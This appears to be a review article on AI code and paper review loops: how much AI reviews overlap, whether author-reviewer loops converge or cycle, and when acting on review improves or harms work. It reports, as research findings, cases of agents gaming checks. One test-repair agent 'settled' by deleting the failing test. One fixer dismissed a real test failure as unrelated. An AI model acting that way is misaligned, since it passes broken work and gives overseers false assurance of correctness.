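*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search for vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten reviewer agents unanimously but wrongly confirmed that an attacker could send altered messages and learn about the encrypted content from OpenSSL's responses. They all assumed that a message with correctly formatted padding would yield the real key. An altered message with correct padding actually yields a wrong key, which fails a later check, so the attacker sees the same response whether or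 not the padding is correct. A separate agent refuted the finding by compiling the library and running three test cases.

Reviewers that agree can also miss a real problem. In the image library lcms2, Agarwal's agents unanimously dismissed a vulnerability because triggering it seemed to require a file of at least 174 MB. Another agent, told to look for ways to make the attack work, found a 4.8 KB trigger, and the vulnerability later received an official identifier. These cases show that ten agreeing reviews may amount to much less than ten independent pieces of evidence, but they are individual cases from one person's project and don't show how often unanimous reviewers are wrong.

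### The complaint that AI reviews are too alike

Journal editors ask several people to review a paper because they expect each to notice different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reviewers also notice different things. The study covered 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Each paper had its original human reviews and one review from each of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from these reviews.

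The researchers then paired each criticism with every criticism from the paper's other reviewers, and a calibrated AI judge decided which pairs matched. To match, two criticisms had to make the same objection to the same part of the paper. When both reviewers were AIs, about 21% of pairs matched, compared with about 3% when both were human.

Part of this difference comes from review length. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms and averaged about four, while the human reviewers averaged about nine. Two identical lists of four criticisms match in 4 of 16 possible pairs, or 25%, but two identical lists of nine match in only 11%. Length doesn't explain the whole difference, because the AI figure is close to the 25% that identical lists of four would give, while the human figure is far below 11%.

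Compared with people, the AI reviewers were less redundant. One AI reviewer raised 27% of the criticisms that a given human had made, about the same share as a second human did. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human had made, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore adds new points, but a second and third add much less. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the same parts of the papers as the humans but made only 46% of the same criticisms.

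Each model reviewed each paper only once, so these figures measure overlap between models, not between runs of one model. This makes the result more worrying for teams that hope to get diverse reviews by mixing models from different companies.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) call this excessive agreement a "hivemind" effect in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. They turned each review into a list of numbers representing its content and language, then measured how closely the lists aligned, with 1 for a perfect match. For 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811 and AI reviews 0.882. The AI reviews also resembled one another across different papers, where reviews by GPT-5.1 scored 0.646 and human reviews 0.470.

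The effect was much smaller among the 75,800 reviews that the conference received. Reviews of different papers had a similarity of 0.486 if a detector had labelled them as fully AI-generated, and 0.467 otherwise.

This method can't separate similar criticisms from similar wording. Standard phrases in the summaries can't be the whole cause of the gap between human and AI reviews, because the gap widened when Baumann and colleagues looked only at weaknesses and questions. But questions about quite different things can also share wording. Claude, for instance, used the phrase "how does the method handle" in reviews of 21.7% of the papers.

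In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) avoids much of this problem by extracting the individual criticisms from each review and grouping those that describe the same problem. Gusev defines overlap as the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. Overlap at ICLR rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviews were about the same length in both years, but a third review added fewer new problems, 5.46 compared with 6.12 the year before.

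In 2026–2027, two reviews of the same paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more if a detector flagged both as AI-generated. Style explains little of this, since overlap rose by less than one point when Gusev had a model rewrite human reviews without changing their content. But the detector also flags many human reviews that an AI has only polished, and overlap rose even between reviews it didn't flag. The study therefore links AI use to more repetitive criticism but doesn't show how much of the rise AI use caused.

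The figures also support the case for several reviews. In 2027, a typical review made 7.3 criticisms, so about three-quarters of the criticisms in a third review were still new. But people wrote, or at least submitted, these reviews, probably with different tools and instructions. Repeated runs of one reviewer agent are likely to differ less.

How much reviews differ also depends on the reviewer's design. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports a diversity score of 0.31 for a system of several agents that search the literature in different ways. Panels of human reviewers scored 0.43, and models fine-tuned to write reviews scored between 0.01 and 0.02, meaning they wrote nearly the same review each time. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that training on AI-written reviews also made a model's reviews of the same paper more alike. Neither result shows that the more varied reviews were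 better.

### How reviews can be too varied and too alike

Software developers complain that AI reviews keep changing, while scientists complain that they are all the same. Both can be right, because a reviewer is much more likely to notice some problems than others.

Suppose a piece of work has four obvious problems, which the reviewer always reports, and four that it never notices. It also has 20 minor flaws, each of which the reviewer reports with probability 0.2. An average review has eight findings, half of them minor. Any two reviews share the four obvious problems but an average of only 0.8 minor ones (20 × 0.2²). A developer who has fixed the obvious problems therefore sees mostly new complaints in each round, while an editor comparing reviews of the same unrevised paper sees the same main criticisms every time.

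Three runs combined would produce about 14 findings, and the recurrence filter would cut these to about six. Neither list would include the four problems that the reviewer never finds.

In the Snyk results, Claude Opus 4.6 High had a blind spot of this kind. Its score on the largest application was the same in all five runs, which would make it look reliable to anyone judging by consistency. But in every run it missed all the reference findings of path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

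A different model can catch some of the problems that another misses. Neither Opus 4.6 configuration ever reported the reference finding of cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a user's browser send unwanted requests, while the other three configurations always did. But some problems are missed by many models. In Dong's study, 40 runs across six groups of models left 32 of the 110 defective programs unblocked.

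The example assumes that the unstable findings are minor, which may not always be true. Tal and colleagues don't report how serious the one-off findings were, and some may have been the most valuable in the set. But if most are minor or spurious, the variation is of little use to a review loop. Each round would give the author agent new small requests, while the problems the reviewer can't detect would remain.

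## Whether review loops settle

A review loop can end when the work stops changing, the reviewer stops raising blocking findings, or the loop reaches its round limit. None of these proves that the work is correct. The work can stop changing while the reviewer still objects, for example if the author agent answers every finding with an edit that does nothing. The reviewer can stop objecting because it happened to miss a bug this time. A round limit ends the loop whatever state the work is in.

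Whether a review loop settles should depend on why the reviewer contradicts itself. If the contradictions are mostly noise, the work should soon settle, apart from small fluctuations. If the reviewer has no memory or no settled standard, some loops should keep returning to earlier versions, as happened with the two versions of the shipping function. Researchers have seen both outcomes, but under very different conditions.

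### Text that stops changing

The clearest case of settling is in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a major machine-learning conference, ten times each, giving it only the latest version each time. They measured each change as the number of characters that had to be inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version.

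At temperature zero, the first revision changed 5.9% of the text on average and the tenth changed 0.03%. Every abstract came back completely unchanged at some point, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 47 of the 50 did so, after an average of 4.7 rounds. The average change Δ at the default temperature closely followed the curve

Δ_t ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

where t is 0 for the first revision. The first term shrinks by about 60% per round. The second stays the same, so on this curve the model goes on changing about 0.7% of the text indefinitely, mostly punctuation and small points of phrasing.

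An abstract that came back unchanged in one round could still change in a later one. At the default temperature, only 56% of the abstracts came back unchanged in the last round. Even at temperature zero, four of the 50 changed in the last round after coming back unchanged in an earlier one. A fully deterministic model would have returned the same text in every later round, so the randomness that remains in these services at temperature zero was enough to restart the editing.

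Abstracts polished by one model are an easy case. The same model decides what is wrong and how to fix it, so no separate reviewer can object to the solution. Its instructions were to keep sentences that were already optimal and avoid unnecessary paraphrasing, which is close to telling it when to stop. The abstracts were short and already published, and the model had to preserve every claim and number, which left little to change except the wording. In code, a change to one function can break another, which gives the reviewer a good reason to raise a new finding. Wu and colleagues warn that code may behave differently.

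### Reviews that stop finding problems

Some evidence comes from harder work. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that translated a theorem from quantum physics, with its proof, into the language of the proof checker Lean. Review agents looked for problems such as missing assumptions and mismatches with the source papers, repair agents fixed them, and the review ran again. These cycles typically took two or three rounds, though Lu and colleagues give no counts.

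Conditions were favourable, because the reviewers could compare the work with published papers and Lean checked every proof independently. The project was also designed to avoid some endless loops. When an agent proposed a change to the code, an automated reviewer commented on it once, and a repair agent then worked through the comments until it had cleared them or used five rounds. The repaired version wasn't reviewed again, because that might have started an endless loop. A loop with only one review is much easier to finish, since the list of comments can't grow, but a problem introduced by the last repair may go unnoticed.

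The agents' work still contained serious errors. Human supervisors reviewed the project's written plan six times and found 10 to 30 issues each time. In one early case, the agents had added an assumption that limited the theorem to a much smaller class of systems. Lean accepted the proof because the narrower theorem was also true, so a person had to notice that it was the wrong theorem.

*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes a longer loop, in which Claude agents checked 7,152 lines of written instructions, spread over eight files, for a seven-agent software pipeline. They looked for inconsistencies, which were fixed between rounds. Over nine rounds, the agents found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. The loop settled, but the count rose three times before it reached zero.

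Part of the reason is that the agents saw more as the audit went on. In the first two rounds they read one file at a time, and they didn't read all eight together until round six. All five defects that Calboreanu rated as high severity were mismatches between files, and the agents found none of them before round four. A loop that treated only high-severity findings as blocking would have approved the files in round one with all five defects still in them.

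Calboreanu stopped after one clean round but recommends waiting for two in a row. In a separate test with five planted defects, Claude Opus 4.8 missed the most serious defect in one of three runs. Three runs are too few to estimate a miss rate. But if a reviewer had a one-in-three chance of missing a defect in each round, independent of other rounds, requiring a second clean round would cut the risk of letting it through from 33% to 11%.

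### Loops that go in circles

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, provide the best evidence that review loops can cycle. They had two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, repeatedly look for bugs in C++ programs and fix them. The programs were 800 solutions to 20 competitive programming problems, some correct and some not. In one version, the model rewrote the whole file each round, and in the other it replaced one short passage.

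The model saw only the current program each round, so without randomness, a loop must repeat forever once an earlier version returns. Many loops did this, especially when the model made one small edit at a time. In one example, Gemini changed a length from l − k + 1 to l − k in one round and changed it back in the next. Its explanation for the first change supported the formula it was removing.

Some cycles alternated between a program that passed all its tests and one that failed. In such a loop, whether the user gets working code depends on whether the round limit is even or odd.

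Other loops stopped changing the code while the model was still reporting a bug. Sometimes the model replaced the faulty passage with an identical one. Sometimes it tried to replace a passage that wasn't in the file. A program that checked only for changes in the code would have counted both cases as settled.

These models were weak by current standards, and they received neither the earlier versions nor a description of what the program was supposed to do. Either gap, or both, could have caused the cycles. The experiment shows that removing randomness doesn't prevent reversals, but it can't show how often a strong reviewer with a specification would produce such cycles.

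Real test results don't always end a loop either. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes agents that repaired automated software tests by repeatedly running and editing them. Three of ten families of test scenarios never settled. One produced 113 consecutive reports, each after all 16 permitted retries, without a single test that would run. In another family, one scenario seemed to settle at the seventh retry, but only because the agent had deleted the test case, leaving nothing to fail. The study attributes these problems to the feedback, since a failed run didn't show whether the fault lay in the test or in an unstable environment.

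### When reviewers agree on the flaw but not the fix

Several reviewers can keep a loop going even if none of them contradicts itself. Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* describes a 2026 run in which an author agent built a secure way to change a user's email address. The user had to enter a password and confirm the change through the old address, but the agent left in place an older function that could change the address without either step.

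In round one, the security reviewer reported this bypass as a blocking finding. The author agent made the old function refuse any request that contained an email address, which broke programs that routinely sent back the whole user record. The agent fixed the breakage in round two, and four reviewers then reported the bypass again. The loop reached its limit after three rounds and about half an hour, with the bypass still open and 37 findings unresolved, seven of them blocking.

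One reviewer wanted the old function to "reject" requests with an email address, another wanted it to "strip" the address from the request, and a third wanted it to "ignore" the address. Rejecting a request returns an error, while stripping or ignoring the address accepts the request and leaves the stored address unchanged. Contrast Security argues that the author agent received these remedies as a flat list and couldn't satisfy all three at once.

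The wording can't be the whole explanation, because stripping the address and ignoring it look the same to whoever sends the request, and either would have closed the bypass. The company also suggests that the agent struggled because it revised one file at a time, while the fix required two functions to work together. Still, one written sentence about what the old function should do with an email address would have removed the disagreement.

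This is one run, published by a security vendor that says most of its runs converge. The vendor doesn't say what share do, so the run is weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

A loop with one reviewer can get stuck simply because the reviewer sees too little of the code. joshtronic's *Observations From Building a PR Review Loop* describes a reviewer that saw only the changed lines of a pull request and raised every possible problem it couldn't rule out. On large changes it kept asking for more work until the loop called in the developer. It helped to tell the author agent that the reviewer had seen only the changed lines, and to let it dismiss a finding if it had checked the code and could state what it found. More loops then ended in approval, but the developer gives no figures, and approval doesn't show that the dismissals were right.

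### The cost of demanding a clean review

Even faultless work can have trouble leaving a loop if every reviewer has to approve it in the same round. Suppose that each of k reviewers has a probability q of raising at least one spurious blocking finding. All of them approve with probability (1 − q)^k, so the expected number of reviews until a clean one is

1 / (1 − q)^k

With four reviewers and q = 0.3, the chance that a round is clean, meaning no reviewer raises a problem, is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. It takes 4.2 rounds on average to get a clean one, and the chance of getting none in three rounds is (1 − 0.24)³, or about 44%.

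| Reviewers | Chance of a spurious blocking finding, per reviewer | Expected reviews | No approval within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 4% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 44% |
| 8 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 84% |

Waiting for two clean rounds in a row, as Calboreanu recommends, takes far more rounds when false alarms are common. If a round is clean with probability p, the expected number of rounds is (1 + p)/p². That is about 2.3 for one reviewer with a false-alarm probability of q = 0.1, but about 21.5 for four reviewers with q = 0.3.

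The calculation assumes that the work is faultless and stays that way, that q is the same for every reviewer and every round, and that all the reviews are independent. The last assumption is the weakest. If four reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, all four are more likely to approve the work in the same round, and it gets through sooner. But if a reviewer repeats its mistakes from round to round, some faultless work will never get through. Reviewers often seem to repeat their mistakes this way, since most of the rejections that Farrag reran stayed rejections.

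The work may not stay faultless either, because an author agent that acts on a false finding can introduce a real bug. The next finding would then be justified, and the loop would take even longer.

A q of 0.3 is probably too high for simple tasks. Farrag found a q of 5.9% for newer models on short programs. At that rate, four independent reviewers would need 1.3 rounds on average to approve, and would fail to approve within three rounds only 1% of the time. Nobody seems to have measured q for large pull requests, where the requirements are vaguer and there is more to object to.

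### Deciding when to stop

A round limit is the simplest stopping rule, and every loop needs one in case its other rules fail. But it ends a successful loop and a hopeless one in the same way. Contrast Security's main recommendation is to record which happened, so that nobody mistakes work that ran out of rounds for work that passed.

A program can also decide when to stop by measuring how much the work changes. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proposes stopping when the meaning of the text has barely changed for several rounds in a row, with the critic's approval and a fixed limit as further conditions. *AstroReview* (2025), a system that reviews and revises telescope proposals, requires both the text and the reviewer's score to be stable. Either signal can mislead on its own. The text sometimes looks stable because the author agent has made only superficial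 edits without addressing the criticism, and two scores can match by chance.

Rules that compare only the last two versions can miss a cycle, because the work keeps changing by the same amount every round. Wang-Lin and colleagues compared each new version with all the earlier ones, which takes almost no computation and catches any exact repetition.

Stopping before the reviewer is satisfied may also be better. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) found that three models gained less from each further round of refinement, while the cost rose roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. A stopping rule based on one optimised threshold did better than always stopping after the same number of rounds.

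*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) adds that another round can do harm. Let Q be the probability that the current version is correct, α the chance that a round of repair fixes an incorrect version, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. After one more round, the probability is

Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α

Another round raises Q, the probability that the work is correct, only if Q is below α/(α + β), where α is the chance that a round fixes incorrect work and β is the chance that it breaks correct work. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, another round helps as long as the work is less than 75% likely to be correct. Work that is already 90% likely to be correct would fall to 84%. Teams rarely know these numbers and can't learn them from a round limit or a run of approvals. The paper therefore recommends a conservative choice when there is little evidence.

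Contrast Security suggests a rule that needs no such estimates. If the number of blocking findings hasn't fallen between the last two rounds, the loop hands the work to a person. A finding that appears in two consecutive rounds is another warning sign. This would have caught the company's own failed run before it reached the limit.

The rule would also raise false alarms. Applied to all the findings in Calboreanu's audit, it would have called in a person after round three, when the count rose from 8 to 12. The loop was working, and later rounds found 16 more defects, including all five serious ones. Calling in a person takes up that person's time, but it is much safer than stopping, because the person can let the loop continue. The person can also supply a missing decision, which extra rounds can't do.

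### Settling the review before editing

The Contrast run went wrong partly because the author agent began editing before the reviewers had agreed on a remedy. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) tested a procedure that prevents this. A reviewer agent reviews the code, and a critic agent checks whether each finding is real and whether the reviewer missed anything. The reviewer responds, and the two continue until they agree or have had five exchanges. The author agent edits the code only after this discussion ends, and then a new review begins.

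Qiu and Gill ran all the agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 105 programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, the procedure solved 87%. The same model solved 77% without review, 77% with one reviewer and 75% with two independent reviewers. MARS, in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth agent combines their reviews, solved 82%. On 500 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, the procedure solved 75.2%, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% without review. The procedure used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the model without review.

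The two agents could agree and still be wrong. On SWE-PRBench, which compares AI reviews of 100 pull requests with those of human reviewers, the first version of the two-agent system scored an F1 of 0.457, below the 0.495 of a single reviewer. In one case the critic pointed out a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. They changed the instructions to make the critic say whether its objection rested on specific code and to make the reviewer cite code when answering doubts. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. They had studied failures on this benchmark before changing the instructions, so the improvement may be smaller on other pull requests.

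Freezing the code doesn't stop the agents from agreeing on unnecessary work. In one SWE-bench task, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately, a case the issue didn't mention. The critic didn't reject the question, the author agent wrote code for it, and the patch failed the hidden tests. The model working without review produced a smaller patch that passed.

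The procedure can still add unnecessary rounds, because it accepts the work only if the reviewer finds no flaws and the critic agrees at once. A spurious finding therefore leads to another round even if the critic refutes it. Qiu and Gill don't report how many rounds their loops took, so their results support the claim that settling the review first produces better code, but not yet the claim that it ends the loop sooner.

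### Going back to the best version

A loop that swings between good and bad versions can deliver an earlier version instead of the last one. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at Massachusetts General Hospital. The system used a language model to detect symptoms in medical notes and repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions after studying its errors. It learned from 200 notes, and the researchers tested each version on another 200. Doctors had labelled all 400.

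When the system raised too many false alarms, it tightened the instructions, began to miss real cases, and then loosened the instructions again. This back-and-forth happened at temperature zero. For brain fog, a symptom in only 3% of the notes, the share of real cases it detected ranged from all to none over seven rounds. In the rounds when it detected none, it still classified at least 95% of the notes correctly, because so few patients had the symptom.

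Further rounds made the results worse for all three symptoms:

| Symptom | F1 after round 1 | F1 after round 7 | Best F1 in any round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 (round 2) |
| Chest pain | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 (round 1) |
| Shortness of breath | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 (round 6) |

Cagan and colleagues first added a guiding agent, which made the system try another direction whenever a round brought no improvement. For brain fog, this gave the best score so far on the notes the system learned from, but an F1 of zero on the others. They then tried a selector agent, which let all seven rounds finish and picked the version with the best score on the notes the system learned from. It chose the round-one version every time. That avoided the collapse, but stopping after the first round would have given the same results without running the other six.

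The selector missed the much better second version for brain fog because it had so few cases to compare. At 3% prevalence, a set of 200 notes contains about six cases, so one case more or less can change which version looks best.

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), CLAI's summary of its own research, concludes that it is better to let an unstable process run and choose afterwards than to steer it. Three symptoms and one older model, Llama 3.1 70B, are too little evidence for such a broad conclusion. The summary also attributes stronger swings to the guiding agent, but the paper reports weaker swings on the notes the system learned from and poor results on new ones.

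For software, keeping every version and choosing among them is easy if the team has tests, which can serve the same purpose as the labelled notes. If the loop alternates between a working program and a broken one, the team could use a good test to pick the working one, whatever the round limit. Without tests, the loop would have to rank versions by the reviewer's own scores, and the top version might be one that happened to get a lenient review.

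## Whether following the reviewer improves the work

A loop that settles may have made the work better or worse. When the author agent acts on the reviewer's findings, it may fix real problems, but it may also break things that worked.

The formula in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* for judging whether another round helps also works for review as a whole. If a share a of the drafts is already correct, and review repairs an incorrect draft with probability r and breaks a correct one with probability d, the share of correct work changes by

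(1 − a)r − ad

With r = 0.2 and d = 0.05, review adds 5 percentage points if 60% of the drafts are correct, but subtracts 2.5 points if 90% are. The break-even point, r/(r + d), is 80% here. If a team switches to a better author agent, the same reviewer may therefore start to lower the share of correct drafts.

Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that review has to meet a much higher standard to help when most drafts are already correct. If 75% of drafts are correct, r, the share of incorrect drafts that review repairs, has to be more than three times d, the share of correct drafts that it breaks. If 95% are correct, r has to be more than 19 times d, so review that breaks over 5.3% of correct drafts does net harm even if it repairs every incorrect one.

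A final score doesn't reveal r and d. *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026) compared two kinds of feedback on 200 answers, 124 of them correct from the start. The first kind repaired five wrong answers and spoiled three correct ones, for a final score of 126. The second repaired one and spoiled none, for a final score of 125. With so few changes, the difference in repairs and damage may be chance, but a team that looked only at the final scores wouldn't notice it.

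### Who wrote the draft

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates on 116 competitive programming problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions, then reviewed their own and each other's. The reviewer couldn't run the code, and it wrote the final version itself. Hidden tests checked whether the programs were correct before and after review.

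| Author | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts by 12.9 points and made Claude's worse by 8.6. The high quality of Claude's drafts explains only part of the difference. If GPT-5.5 had repaired and broken Claude's programs at the same rates as its own, the loss would have been about 1 point. Instead it broke a larger share of Claude's correct programs and repaired a smaller share of the incorrect ones, perhaps because Claude's ten failures were on harder problems. The counts are small, so some of the difference may be luck.

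Reitich found a more extreme asymmetry with two older open-weight models, in a set-up only loosely like review. Each model answered 500 arithmetic problems, then answered them again after seeing the other's worked solutions. Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its answers and changed 114 from right to wrong after seeing the work of Mistral, the weaker model. Mistral corrected 263 and changed 10 from right to wrong after seeing Llama's work.

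### How review broke working code

*How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), from the AI company Imbue, tested separate reviewer and fixer agents on tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic programming jobs with hidden tests. An implementer agent wrote a change, a reviewer agent commented on it, and a fixer agent acted on the comments. Each worked in its own sandbox and could not see the others' conversations. The reviewer was either Anthropic's Claude Code Review or the open-source tool Vet, and the fixer was either Claude Opus or the weaker Claude Sonnet.

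The mean score didn't change by a statistically significant amount. In more than 70% of trials the score didn't change at all, though the fixer had sometimes made real improvements that the tests didn't cover. In one program, a missing line made the software repeat its set-up every time it looked up a version number, and the fixer added the line. Some scores did rise. One draft initially passed 22 of 23 tests, and every combination of fixer and comment format brought it to 23.

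To measure how often review harms correct work, Imbue took 15 tasks on which the implementer had already passed every test. Vet reported missing tests in six of them and possible errors in two others. After the fixers acted on these findings, the solution to one of the 15 tasks got worse. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 32%. If it were one in 15, a team that gets 90% of its drafts right would need review to repair more than 60% of the rest for a net gain.

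Imbue's main example shows how sound advice can lead to worse code. Opus had correctly repaired the way the web browser qutebrowser reads colours, and the reviewer asked only for more tests. Sonnet added the tests but also rewrote the rounding. An existing test then failed, and Sonnet dismissed the failure as unrelated. Imbue calls it overreach when the fixer changes more than the finding requires.

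Detailed comments made overreach worse. Over 64 trials, Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines when it received the reviewer's full reasoning and 19 when it received only a summary. For Opus the averages were 11 and 9. On one task, Sonnet changed four lines after reading the summary, and the draft still passed 16 of 17 tests. After reading the full comments, it rewrote 113 lines across eight files, and the draft passed only eight tests.

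The original prompt told the fixer to fix the issues the reviewer had identified. Imbue then tried versions that let the fixer skip any fix it wasn't confident about, and Sonnet's worst regressions disappeared. The exact wording of these versions hardly mattered, and Opus behaved much the same with either instruction. Imbue doesn't say how many useful fixes Sonnet skipped, so the softer instruction may have lowered r as well as d.

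### Bad advice and bad execution

In the browser example the reviewer did nothing wrong, which shows that r and d depend on the fixer too. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), which tests automatic correction of scientific claims, splits each rate into two factors:

r = (chance of flagging a wrong item) × (chance that the revision corrects it)

d = (chance of flagging a correct item) × (chance that the revision breaks it)

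Suppose the reviewer flags half of the incorrect drafts and the fixer repairs 40% of those, so that r is 0.2. If the reviewer also flags a quarter of the correct drafts and the fixer breaks a fifth of those, d is 0.05. Halving the reviewer's false alarms would lower d to 0.025 and raise the break-even point from 80% to 89%. Halving the share of wrongly flagged drafts that the fixer breaks would have the same effect, and Imbue's result suggests that one sentence in a prompt can be enough to do this.

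The advice itself could also be much better. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin and Liang, 2026) studied 31,073 CodeRabbit reviews that developers had responded to. Developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, often because a suggestion was a false positive, redundant or out of scope. Developers can be wrong to reject a suggestion, and many of the rejected ones would have done no harm, but an author agent that obeys every request would implement them all.

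Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed bad advice so they could measure only how well models carry out advice. They gave 19 models short writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as an exact word count or a required word in a certain position. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, for instance that the text was 12 words too long. The models could revise each text up to eight times, and there were three types of task, with 480 tasks of each.

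Average success ranged from 17.4% for the small Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. The gaps weren't due to better first drafts, since Llama 3.1 8B still beat the other small models by 42 to 77 points when they all revised identical drafts. One of the Qwen models typically left the word count unchanged when the program's feedback called for anything from 10 words fewer to 20 more.

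Weak models therefore often fail even with perfect advice, while the strongest hardly ever fail on tasks as simple as correcting a word count. Strong models may still do worse on code review, where a finding rarely gives the exact size of the error and a fix can break a function in another file.

In 79% to 90% of the failed runs, depending on the type of task, the model produced a text identical to one of its earlier drafts. The checker never contradicted itself, so an author agent can evidently fall into cycles like those in the previous section even when the reviewer is consistent. Deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from the input made two models 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to escape the repetition on the next attempt, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points. With some other models and tasks, the deletion made escape less likely.

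### Models that review themselves

Without a checker, a model has to find its own mistakes. The best-known negative result is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. GPT-4 answered 200 school mathematics problems and then reviewed its answers, and the number correct fell from 191 to 183. Reitich has since calculated that GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 correct answers to wrong ones, since only nine were wrong to begin with. When Huang and colleagues let it revise only the answers they knew to be wrong, the score rose to 195, but that requires an answer key.

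A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, similarly found no earlier work in which prompting a model to criticise itself had succeeded on general tasks. It found that self-correction did work when reliable outside feedback was available.

Results since then are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models and found that self-review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on school mathematics. Some gains were large. Llama 3.1 8B raised its mathematics score from 17.4% to 43.0% by correcting 381 answers, though it spoiled 44, or 19% of those it had first got right. Its low starting score suggests that some first answers failed because they were incomplete or in the wrong format, which a second attempt could easily fix.

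On the reading questions, instructions that pushed the models harder to change their answers increased harmful changes more than helpful ones. A reviewer prompt that demands a fixed number of flaws could well have the same effect.

Newer models seem to be better at reviewing their own code. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points by rereading its own programs without running them, so Huang and colleagues' result no longer holds for all models. However, Claude Opus 4.7 gained nothing, and Xiang and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-5.5 would have done as well by writing a second solution from scratch.

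Better models may have less to gain because their remaining mistakes are harder to see. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests this explanation after finding that weaker models, such as GPT-3.5, corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. It tested only three models, all older ones, which is too few to establish a trend.

Voting can also limit the damage. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had small open-weight models solve each mathematics problem eight times, criticise and correct every solution over four rounds, and vote on the final answers. They tracked how many answers each round corrected and how many it made wrong. Revisions often went wrong, but turning one correct answer wrong among the eight solutions rarely changed the vote.

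With this method, the small Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 58.0% of one standard set of problems, compared with 29.4% for an ordinary vote over eight solutions. Little of the gain came from the criticism, since the model still scored 55.6% when it revised its solutions without criticising them first. The full method also uses 104 model calls per problem instead of eight, and Bilal and colleagues didn't test ordinary voting with the same amount of computation.

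### Critics that interrupt

Some critics intervene while the agent is still working, so they can disrupt a run that was going to succeed. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict whether an agent would fail. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or showed the agent a warning.

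On HotPotQA, a set of questions that the agents usually answered correctly, no version of this helped. Even with the best version, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5%. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks in which Qwen-3-8B succeeded only 5.8% of the time, the warnings raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

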